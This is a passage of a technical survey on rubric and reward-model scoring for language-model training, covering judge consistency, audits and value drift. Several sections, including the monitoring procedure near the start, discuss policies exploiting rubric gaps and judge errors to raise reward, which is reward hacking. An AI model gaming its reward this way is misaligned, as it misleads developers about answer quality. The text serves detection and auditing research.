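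Removing about 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than removing none. POW3R, which gives extra weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ, averaged 27.0, also worse than leaving the weights unchanged. Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut after the other is removed. If each of two copies has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together and further improved the second judge's scores.

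Other methods rewrite the criteria during training as the policy's behaviour changes.

### A monitoring procedure

These studies suggest the following routine for a developer training with rubrics:

1. Set aside prompts that training will not use, and save the original model's answers to them.
2. Every 20 to 25 steps, have the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer score the current policy's answers with the full rubric. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The warning sign is the training judge's score rising while the other levels off or falls.
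3. Have a judge without the rubric compare the same answers with the original model's, in both orders. Ask about factual errors and relevance separately, since one overall verdict can hide a loss in either.
4. Track average length, the share of answers that hit the length limit, and phrases or layouts that are becoming more common. Read some high-scoring answers from early and late in training side by side.
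5. Save the policy at each check. When the outside scores stop improving, return to the best saved version, and confirm the choice on prompts that played no part in making it.

The second and third steps also help to locate the fault.

| Stronger judge with the rubric | Judge without the rubric | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score levels off or falls while the training judge's rises | Prefers the original or an earlier version | Judge errors, possibly with gaps in the rubric | The judge, compound criteria, and checks that code could do |
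| Score rises along with the training judge's | Prefers the original or an earlier version | Gaps in the rubric | Add criteria for errors, padding and irrelevance |
| Score rises along with the training judge's | Prefers the current policy | No sign of exploitation | Nothing yet, but keep checking |

If a stronger judge is too expensive to run regularly, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a substitute that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

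$$\Delta = \text{average log-probability without the rubric} - \text{average log-probability with it}$$

Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write answers that satisfy the rubric without being prompted to. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. But Δ compares the policy with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

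A developer using a single reward model can follow most of the same routine, with a strong judge or human raters assessing whole answers. If their ratings fall while the reward rises, the developer knows training has gone too far. Identifying which quality the reward model overvalues takes further tests, and correcting the error usually means collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model.

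## Testing whether scores are consistent

A developer can learn about the policy by comparing scores from different points in training, but only if the scorer itself is consistent. A scorer can be consistent in one way but not in another, so there are four separate things to test.

| Test | Per-prompt specification | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, scored again | Judge each answer five times with one rubric | Score each answer twice |
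| Same prompt, new specification | Write three rubrics for the prompt and rank the same answers with each | Retrain on a different sample of comparisons and rank the same answers with both models |
| Same meaning, different words | Reword or reorder the criteria, then reword the answers | Reword the answers |
| Similar prompts | Write separate rubrics for two nearly identical prompts and score matching answers | Score matching answers to both prompts |

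The best answers to test on are several rollouts from the current policy, because those are what the scorer has to tell apart in training. The developer should record both how far the scores move and how many pairs of rollouts change order. A movement of 0.05 is harmless if two rollouts score 0.3 apart, but it can reverse their order if they score 0.02 apart.

### The same answer scored again

A single reward model with frozen weights gives the same input the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A judge usually samples its verdict, so it can give the same input different verdicts on different runs.

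Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, measured how much scores vary when the same code is judged repeatedly. In their method, an agent explores a software project and writes a rubric of about ten weighted yes/no criteria for a requested change. GPT-5.4 then judges each patch (a proposed version of the change) without running the code. It judged 400 patches five times each with the rubrics fixed, and 275 got an identical score every time. The average standard deviation was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4.8% of the verdicts on individual criteria varied between runs. Middling scores varied more than high ones.

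Letting the judge reason for longer made its scores less consistent, raising the standard deviation to 0.030, and used about ten times as many tokens. It also moved the average score of 107 patches by more than 0.10, though the experiment doesn't show which setting was more accurate.

One changed verdict shifts the score more when the rubric is short. If the judge wrongly credits message B with giving Dana's date, B's score rises from 0.76 to 1.00 and overtakes A's 0.90.

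Averaging repeated scores reduces this kind of noise, so *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* averaged 25 scores for each criterion. If the errors are independent, this cuts the standard deviation to a fifth. With 3, 5 or 10 scores, the trained policies did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but their gains on FollowBench became less reliable, especially for constraints on content and situation. Extra scores therefore seem most useful for requirements that are hard to judge.

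When a judge compares two answers, its choice can also depend on which answer comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test in which a judge compares every pair from a set of six answers in both orders. In the easy version, six models of different strengths wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, which is closer to a group of rollouts. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted.

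| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from only 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people. Newer judges may do better than these models, but the rise from easy to hard appeared in all 13 models that Feng and colleagues tested.

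### A new specification for the same prompt

Replacing the rubric changes scores much more than repeating the judgement with the same rubric. Gerek and colleagues had the same model write three rubrics independently for each of 100 coding tasks, then ranked four patches per task with each rubric. The table below shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

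| Measure | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.74 means about 87% of pairs stay in the same order. The four patches included the lowest and highest scorers, so they should have been fairly easy to rank. For all 1,451 patches submitted for these tasks, τ was only about 0.67. Rollouts from a single policy would probably be harder to rank than either set.

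The three sets of rubrics had similar average accuracy, even though the rankings for many individual tasks changed from one set to another. The chance that a rubric scored a working patch above a failing one was 84%, 84% and 82% for the three sets.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives a general set of criteria from preference data. Five runs on different samples gave accuracies with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.4 points, but the five sets of criteria could still have given different judgments on many individual answers.

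These figures also suggest how to divide five judgements per answer among rubrics. Making all five with one rubric leaves a standard deviation of about 0.081, because the choice of rubric causes most of the variation. Making one with each of five rubrics would reduce it to about 0.037. The mean of those five scores approximates the average over possible rubrics in the survey by Shan and Shao. The benefit to GRPO may be smaller, since part of the variation raises or lowers the scores of all the answers to a prompt together.

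Developers who have only one rubric can use a less demanding check. Yazdani and colleagues split a rubric into random halves and compare the rankings that the halves produce. If the rankings differ, the result probably depends heavily on which criteria the writer happened to include. Both halves may still lack the same important requirement even if their rankings agree. Developers who have a trusted expert rubric can instead compare its rankings with those from their own rubric, as *GenRubric* (2026) does for questions in health, finance and law. It compares rankings rather than scores because the two rubrics may use different score ranges.

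A different model may also apply the criteria differently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models each wrote criteria for four datasets, usually five to eight for each, and then scored answers with them. Each set of criteria applied to a whole dataset, such as dialogue replies, rather than to a single prompt.

The study concludes that models apply their own criteria consistently but differ from one another. This slightly overstates their consistency. When models scored the same answers with and without worked examples, their self-agreement ranged from 41% to 92%, and nine of the 20 figures were below 70%.

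Agreement between models depended on the subject. On dialogue, the models applied Llama's criteria with a reliability of 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. For GPT-4o's criteria, reliability ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On summaries of biomedical papers, reliability was below 0.2 for all of Llama's and GPT-4o's criteria.

The main cause of that last result may be that the judges knew too little about the subject, rather than the rubrics, because the judges' scores also had little relation to human scores on the biomedical summaries when people had written the criteria. Either way, a developer who changes the judge partway through training may also change the standard, even if the rubrics stay the same.

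Retraining a single reward model is the equivalent of writing a new rubric. Retraining can also change rankings, but it happens rarely and affects all prompts at once. This kind of variation does not occur within one training run.

### The same meaning in different words

A judge should give the same verdict when a criterion is reworded without changing its meaning. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested several scoring methods with original, reordered and paraphrased rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Scores tended to shift more with methods that gave the judge the rubric text more directly. The paper's own method first converts the rubric into a locked scoring specification, and its results stayed fairly stable. The method also adjusts the distribution of scores afterwards, so locking the wording may not be the only reason for the stability. The difference between methods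 was smaller when the original rubric was short and clear.

Changing the format of a rubric can matter less than changing its criteria. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judges grade reports on security weaknesses in artificial cloud systems. The team had planted the weaknesses, so it knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every criterion. With six hand-written criteria, 95.8% of correct reports passed when the judge saw a checklist or scored each criterion from 1 to 5, and 97.9% passed when it saw the same criteria as a paragraph.

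Format did matter on a second dataset, in which judges checked whether answers were faithful to their sources. Judges passed 41.2% of faithful answers when the ten criteria were written as a checklist and 75.0% when written as a paragraph. The change in format also changed how the verdicts combined, because one doubtful item is enough to fail an answer on a checklist, whereas a judge reading a paragraph can decide that the item is minor.

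Bagaria and colleagues found that a criterion's text alone predicts the judge's verdict better than chance. Some of this is to be expected, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers will fail "cites three clinical trials" and pass "is written in English." The result might also suggest that judges react to wording instead of content. Rewording a criterion while keeping its meaning would test that more cleanly.

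The form of the question can also change which answer a judge prefers. Feng and colleagues compared each model's scores for individual answers with its choices when shown two answers together. On the hard set, even the most consistent model's scores agreed with its choices only 41.5% of the time. A developer who validates a judge on pairs and then trains on individual scores is therefore relying on a different measurement from the one they validated.

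There is less evidence on how reward models score paraphrased answers. The clearest example is the two acceptable sentences that Skywork scored very differently in the checklist study. They described different scenes, so they were not exact paraphrases, and one pair cannot show how common the problem is. A proper test would reword each rollout without changing its facts, then check whether the score changes by more than the usual difference between rollouts. Judges need the same test, since an answer's style can influence them too.

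### Similar prompts

Suppose the company also has to write to Omar, whose refund will arrive on 21 March. The prompt is otherwise the same as Dana's, and messages A and B differ from hers only in the name and, in A, the date. The rubric writer works on each prompt separately and, for Omar, replaces one criterion with another of the same weight.

| Rubric | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's rubric | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
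| Omar's, with "explains the cause of the delay" instead of "avoids promising compensation" | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Omar's, with "acknowledges the wait" instead of "gives the new date" | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

In the second row, both messages lose 0.31 because neither explains the cause. A's lead doesn't change, so GRPO would treat this pair the same way for both customers. But the policy would no longer lose reward for promising Omar compensation, even though the company's rule is the same for him and Dana.

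The third row is worse for training because the policy would learn opposite lessons from two almost identical requests. Both messages acknowledge the wait, and B also thanks Omar, so the reward now favours the message without a date.

No published study appears to measure this directly with nearly identical prompts. The closest evidence comes from *RubricRM* (2026), which writes rubrics for judging generated images. Five rubrics for the same instruction had an average similarity of 0.763 in their criteria, while rubrics for different instructions of the same type had a similarity of 0.597. A developer would want this difference in criteria that adapt to the prompt. The lower figure does not show unequal treatment, because two instructions of the same type can still ask for very different images.

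Gerek and colleagues found that independently written rubrics disagree even when the prompt is identical. Such rubrics will probably disagree at least as much for two prompts that differ only in a name and a date.

A developer can make scores more consistent by grouping near-duplicate prompts and writing one rubric for each group, with the names and dates filled in afterwards. The developer can also show the rubric writer examples from similar prompts. *RubricRAG* (2026) does this and produces rubrics closer to human-written ones, but that doesn't guarantee that rubrics for similar prompts will match each other. Rules that apply to every customer, such as the ban on unauthorised compensation, can come from a constitution.

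A single reward model uses the same weights for Dana and Omar, so it doesn't rely on separately written standards. Its scores can still change with irrelevant details of the prompt, so it needs testing too. The developer can swap the names and dates in the prompt and answers, then check whether A still scores higher than B.

### When scores must be comparable across prompts

GRPO is unaffected when both of Omar's messages score 0.31 lower, but the drop matters if the developer keeps every answer that scores above 0.7 as training data. Both messages would qualify under Dana's rubric, but neither would under the first version of Omar's rubric. Per-prompt offsets in a single reward model's scores cause the same problem.

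A fixed score threshold can be unreliable even for known-correct answers. Gerek and colleagues scored the official solution to each of 500 coding tasks against that task's rubric. The average was 0.81, but a threshold of 0.74 would reject a quarter of the solutions, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. Low scores may reflect real shortcomings in some solutions, and unnecessary rubric requirements or judging errors in others. Gerek and colleagues conclude that raw scores are comparable only between patches judged with the same rubric.

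A threshold that requires an answer to meet every criterion is especially sensitive to the rubric's length. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and these mistakes are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers pass. With three criteria, about 86% pass. Prompts with longer rubrics would therefore contribute less training data even if the answers to them were equally good.

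Filtering on the gap between two answers' scores removes any constant added to both, but it doesn't correct for differences in scale. Suppose Omar's rubric keeps Dana's four criteria and adds a fifth, with a weight of 0.9, that neither message meets. A's lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.11 because the total weight is larger, so a filter on the total score is more likely to discard the pair. The checklist study avoided this by keeping the pairs with the largest difference on any single criterion. For its reward models, it filtered on the raw score gap, which favours prompts where the model's scores happen to be widely spread.

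A safer filter keeps the best one or two answers to each prompt, but these may not be good, because all the answers to a prompt may be bad. If the developer has a trusted answer to each prompt, subtracting its score from the other answers' scores also removes the constant and gives some indication of quality.

### Repeatable scores and correct scores

A single reward model applies the same function to everyone, while separately written rubrics may treat Dana and Omar differently for no reason. But a reward model can repeat the same mistake on every prompt. If it overvalues warmth, it will score B higher for both customers, and scoring the messages again won't reveal the error.

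Fixing a rubric before judging restores some consistency. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Compared with judging without a written rubric, this reduced conflicts between the two answer orders by 16.1%. It also reduced by 11.0% the number of verdicts that would have to change for a judge's choices to form a consistent ranking. The researchers argue that judges otherwise change their criteria depending on which answers they see. This is a reason to be cautious about writing new criteria for each pair, as the Open Rubric System does, although the experiment did not test that design.

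The improvement is modest. A judge that contradicted itself on 40% of pairs would still do so on about 34%. Training a judge can help more, though not always. One 7-billion-parameter judge had 35% fewer conflicts than the model it was built from, while a 3-billion-parameter judge trained by a different method had 10% more.

Specific criteria can also make different judges agree more closely. Asgari and colleagues used three Claude models as judges. On a general scale from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as a pass, the models passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports. With the hand-written criteria, each passed between 95.8% and 100%. The low agreement on the general scale came partly from requiring the top mark, which some models give more readily than others. Three models from one company may also agree more than unrelated models would.

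But the same judges agreed just as closely when the rubric was bad. When they used 12 criteria that a model had written, each of the three judges passed between 0% and 4.2% of the correct reports. Most of the criteria that caused these failures covered things the task didn't require, such as advice on fixing the weakness. A fixed rubric can therefore be as consistently wrong as a reward model, so a developer has to check its scores against answers of known quality.

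## Auditing what the reward asks for

Checking scores against answers of known quality can show a developer that a reward is wrong, but not what the reward favours. Finding that out is the job of an auditor, who may be a colleague on another team, a customer or a regulator. An auditor usually asks four questions: what does the reward favour, why did this answer get this score, who decided on the standard, and what has changed since the last version?

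For a single reward model, an auditor can answer only part of the third question from documents. The developer can hand over the annotators' guidelines and comparisons. But nobody decided how much warmth should make up for a missing date, because training set that balance. The auditor has to work out the rest from how the model scores answers or from its internals.

### Changing one thing at a time

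To find out why message B got its score, an auditor can add the date and score it again, then remove two of the apologies and score it again. The edit that changes the score most gives the best available explanation.

A general finding takes many such pairs, and rewriting an answer to add one feature tends to change others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewriting twice. A language model adds the feature to an answer, then rewrites the result to remove it. The paper compares these two rewrites, so both versions carry the rewriter's habits. It tests length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each, and three people judged each pair.

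On average, a model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For the four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork data, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. The three prompted judges tested had similar faults. They preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses a judge with rubrics should therefore run this test as well.

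The training comparisons may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 of them, when only one answer used a list, annotators had picked that answer 65.5% of the time. Retraining on extra pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature is marked as worse reduced the conflict rate from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the conflicts remained.

### Searching for what the model likes and dislikes

Controlled pairs only test features that the auditor has thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoid this limit by scoring every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this with ten open reward models, some with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and others with about 256,000.

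Two models from the same developer gave different results. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top, and the other put "freedom" first. One model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the other mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". In a related test on more than 7,000 people, things and concepts, visitors to a ranking website placed "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in rejected answers in the safety data.

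Scoring one-word replies can turn up results that few auditors would have planned to test for. But reward models learn from full answers, and a one-word reply is very unlike their training data. A low score for a word on its own doesn't establish that the model would give a lower score to a refund message containing it. The auditor should follow up with controlled pairs of messages that differ only in that word.

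Other methods search among more natural answers. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to steer the search towards answers it misjudges, on the grounds that each model has its own errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible reasons for a model's choices and filters them with counterfactual tests. It identified six features that could potentially be used to exploit one 7-billion-parameter reward model, using 50 answer pairs scored by that model. Training three reward models on new pairs with such features planted in the losing answers improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

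### Looking inside the model

A reward model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the state x as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here each f_i is a feature, z_i is how strongly it is present, and nearly all z values are zero. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds this network into the reward model, so that an auditor can trace a score to a few features. The model is trained on ordinary preference pairs and, unlike ArmoRM, needs no separate ratings for each quality. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety features in an existing reward model. It keeps only those with the top relevance rating, then tests them by using them to corrupt or clean preference data.

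These methods come closest to explaining an individual score, but someone still has to name each feature. A feature labelled "gratitude" might also respond to exclamation marks, and the auditor would have to edit some answers to find out.

### Recovering principles from the choices

Inverse constitutional AI starts from the preference data and tries to recover a short list of written principles that would reproduce the choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

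1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the preferred one, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to many pairs and records which answer it favours, or that it doesn't apply.
5. The developers keep the principles that match the real choices most often.

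A judge model then uses the finished list of principles to predict human choices. In the most convincing test, the team reversed the human choices so that the judge could not succeed by relying on its existing preferences. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs with the recovered principles and 27% without them. The principles made little difference on the original choices because GPT-4o's choices already matched them.

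The method can also reveal unwanted preferences. On two large datasets, "select the response that is overly lengthy" matched about 57% of the choices and applied to nearly every pair. "Select the response that is overly general and vague" matched only 26% to 27% of the choices where it applied, so people usually picked the other answer. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often favored vague responses. The datasets differ, but the contrast is a reason to run the method on the reward model's own choices as well as its training data.

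*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the data such lists reproduce, averaging results over six language models and three datasets. A judge given up to 30 recovered principles matched 64.5% of new choices, or 65.5% after the team refined the principles, compared with 50% for guessing. No list could reach 100% because people disagree with each other, as InstructGPT's contractors often did, but the lists still miss a good deal.

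The judge also accounts for some of that 64.5%, because a list of principles does not settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose an auditor recovers three principles, listed from most to least accurate: prefer specific facts, prefer warmth, prefer answers that thank the user. The first favours A and the other two favour B. A majority vote picks B, while following the most accurate principle picks A. In the study, using the same principles, the judge and a majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs, or 78% with the refined principles. Small decision trees, which a person could check by hand, did worst, with 58.0% before refinement. One reason is that a tree needs a very large number of branches to count votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of 29 principles exactly.

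Findeis and colleagues add that the principles are correlations. Several lists may fit the same data equally well, and none proves what the annotators were thinking.

### Reading a per-prompt specification

A per-prompt specification shows directly why a response got its score, as long as a formula combines the verdicts and the reward includes no holistic score. Response B scored 0.76 under Dana's rubric because it lost 0.7 of the 2.9 available points for leaving out the date. Response A lost 0.3 points for not thanking her. If the company thinks that penalty is silly, it can delete the criterion and recalculate every affected score.

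In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) train image generators and argue that per-prompt criteria make the reward auditable, so users can inspect and adjust it. Their reward is the share of ten yes/no criteria that an image meets, so a score of 0.7 always means that the image failed three criteria, which a reader can identify.

If a model wrote the rubric and no person read it, then no person has approved the standard, however clear it looks. There may also be too many rubrics to read. WildChecklists, the dataset behind *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, has 130,000 checklists. At one minute each, reading them all would take about a year of full-time work.

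An auditor can read a random sample instead. If a share p of the rubrics has a certain fault, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the sample size has to be

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

With p at 1%, that gives 299.

| Share of rubrics with the fault | Sample if the reader always notices it | Sample if the reader notices it half the time |
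|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An audit that finds no faults in 299 rubrics could still miss one that occurs in just under 1% of WildChecklists, which would affect more than 1,000 prompts.

Faults may also be concentrated in one kind of prompt. Suppose 1% of the prompts concern refunds, and a tenth of their rubrics fail to penalise unauthorised promises of compensation. Those faulty rubrics are 0.1% of the total, so a general sample of 299 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. A sample of 29 refund rubrics has a 95% chance. The auditor should group the rubrics by topic and sample the sensitive groups separately. For a known fault, such as criteria that contain "at least one of", the auditor can run a text search over the whole collection.

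Omissions, such as the missing limit on apologies in Dana's rubric, are harder to find because there is no text to search for. The checklist team trained policies without its universal criterion before noticing that it was missing. It helps to list what a rubric should contain before reading it, and then compare the two.

### Checking how the judge applies the criteria

An auditor can't tell from a rubric, even a complete one, how the judge will interpret it, and a generative reward model may write criteria that don't determine its score. Clifford and colleagues found that when two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they favoured the same answer only 72% of the time. When one model was asked twice, its answers matched 80.5% of the time.

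*RubricEval* tests judges on 3,486 individual verdicts. Its hard set contains criteria on which four models still disagreed after a second look, with labels that two stronger models agreed on. Scores average a judge's accuracy on criteria that the answer meets and its accuracy on criteria that the answer fails, so guessing gives 50%. On the hard set, GPT-4o scored 56%, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and o3 scored 85%, although o3 was one of the two models that set the labels. These figures understate accuracy on ordinary criteria because the benchmark leaves out everything the four models agreed on at first. The labels matched human judgements in only 85% of the 160 cases that people checked.

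The way a developer asks for the verdicts matters a lot. These are GPT-4.1's scores on a mixture of easy and hard cases.

| What the judge sees | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist at once | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Current models are stronger than these judges, but an auditor still needs figures for the judge the developer uses, prompted the way the developer prompts it.

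*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* introduces RULERS, a method that makes the judge's work easier to check. RULERS converts a rubric into a fixed checklist with scoring rules and stores it with a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites passages from the answer as evidence. A program then confirms, where it can, that the cited passages appear in the answer. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results into a score on the human scale.

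The improvement in accuracy from locking and evidence is uncertain. On student essays, agreement with human scores was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and about 0.68 with either one removed. The stated errors for the reduced versions were larger than those differences, although the differences were in the same direction on all four datasets. The record matters more to an auditor than the accuracy, but it still has gaps. A judge can quote a genuine passage that doesn't support its verdict, as when it cites "sorry you're still waiting" as a plain statement of the delay. The final formula also multiplies some results together, which makes the score harder to trace than a weighted average.

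RULERS locks one rubric for a whole task, such as marking a set of essays, but a developer could store a hash of each prompt's rubric in the same way. Small, natural-looking rubric edits can shift a judge's verdicts while benchmark scores stay the same, and a hash would reveal those edits. But a hash covers only the text that went into it, and Shan and Shao point out that the required form of the judge's output can also affect scores. The record should therefore include the judge's full instructions and its exact version.

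### An audit procedure for each method

For a single reward model:

1. Ask for the annotators' guidelines, the source of each set of comparisons, and the rules for filtering them. Note which labels came from people and which from models.
2. Have the reward model choose between pairs of rollouts, and recover principles from its choices. Test them on new pairs, and run the same judge without the principles to see how much they add.
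3. Turn each worrying principle into at least 100 controlled pairs, and have people judge them as well. With 100 pairs, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.
4. Read the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts, and check whether swapping names or words for groups of people changes the scores.
5. Keep a fixed set of answers and score it with every new version. Read the pairs that change order, since the weights themselves can't be compared line by line.

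For per-prompt specifications:

1. Save each rubric with its hash, its author, its weights and the scoring formula, along with the judge's version and instructions. Save every verdict with the words that the judge cites for it.
2. For each sensitive kind of prompt, list the criteria that a rubric must contain before reading any.
3. Read 299 rubrics drawn at random and at least 29 from each sensitive group. Search the rest for known faults.
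4. Have people label a few hundred of the judge's verdicts, one criterion at a time. Count wrong passes and wrong failures separately, because training can exploit the wrong passes.
5. When anything changes, compare the old and new text, then rescore saved answers. If the text is the same but the verdicts differ, look at the judge, its instructions and its normal variation between runs.

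## Tracking changes in unstated values

A text comparison shows which criteria differ between two rubrics, but a reward can begin to favour something new while its written criteria stay the same. It can also change because a model rewrote the criteria and nobody checked them. Both are drift in implicit values, which is a change in what the reward favours that no person wrote down or decided on. For example, a company's standard has drifted if it switches to a cheaper rubric writer and its refund messages become warmer as a result. The change would be deliberate if the company wanted warmer messages and added a criterion for warmth.

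### Values from raters and base models

A single reward model learns values from its raters, including some that aren't in their guidelines. For example, Anthropic's older human labels of harm came from a period when crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. New raters can therefore apply a different standard even if the guidelines stay the same.

A reward model also gets some of its values from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up an odd result from the 2025 study of one-word answers. Two reward models from the same developer had trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma favoured "love" and the one built on Meta's Llama favoured "freedom". Across the ten reward models in the 2025 study, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently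 they ranked words.

The 2026 study tested ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing ever and half about the worst. It compared their scores for 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two categories. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On the versions about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the versions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, even though the Llama-based and Gemma-based models performed similarly on RewardBench.

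To find out where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. Suppose training starts from a model π₁ and maximises a reward r, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from π₁. The best possible result is a model π₂ whose probabilities are proportional to π₁e^{r/λ}. Rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

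where c(x) is the same for every answer to prompt x. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn one into the other. The ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever use, so the study weights its logarithm by the token's average probability:

$$s(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If a word's probability rises from 5% to 40% (made-up figures), s is 0.47. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the log ratio is larger but s is only about 0.000003.

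By this measure, the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model scores "Freedom" highest and "Love" almost lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The original pretrained versions of the two small models also differed on agency and communion words, so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model.

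Training on preferences reduces the difference but may not remove it. The team trained one reward model from each small base model, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then persisted. Tests with other amounts of data suggested that about 100,000 comparisons are needed to largely overcome the difference. But reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after about 100,000 comparisons.

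One-word answers show that a developer can unintentionally change a reward model's values by retraining it on a newer base model, even with exactly the same data. They don't measure how much the score of a refund message would change. Rubrics carry the same risk of unintended change through the rubric writer and the judge.

### The model that writes the rubric

Every prompt leaves some choices open, and in a per-prompt method the rubric writer makes them. Dana's prompt does not mention compensation. Her rubric gives a weight of 0.9 to "avoids promising compensation", but a different writer might replace this with "offers something to make up for the delay". If message V is answer A plus a £20 voucher, A scores 0.90 and V scores 0.59 under the old rubric, and the new rubric reverses these scores. Switching to the second writer would therefore make training push the policy towards offering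 compensation.

When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to write the rubrics, and left the rest of the scoring unchanged, the overall score on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, but scores in individual categories moved in different directions.

| Category | Rubric only, GPT-5 | Rubric only, Qwen | Full reward, GPT-5 | Full reward, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
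| Factuality | 69.4 | 67.2 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| Precise instructions | 54.4 | 51.3 | 71.0 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics | 84.8 | 86.2 | 88.1 | 89.7 |
| Safety | 84.1 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Focus | 77.5 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Ties | 91.8 | 80.9 | 97.3 | 93.9 |
| Overall | 77.0 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 84.5 |

With rubrics alone, the safety score rose by 3.4 points, while the score for ties, where several answers are equally correct, fell by 10.9. Qwen's rubrics may have favoured some correct answers over others for reasons unrelated to correctness, and unstated values could enter this way. The drop could also have come from the rubrics accepting more wrong answers.

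Accuracy is weak evidence about values because it measures agreement on pairs that have an accepted right answer, whereas values matter most when reasonable people would choose differently. Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide changes that cancel out. Two scorers that are right on 770 and 750 of the same 1,000 pairs could disagree on as few as 20 pairs or as many as 480.

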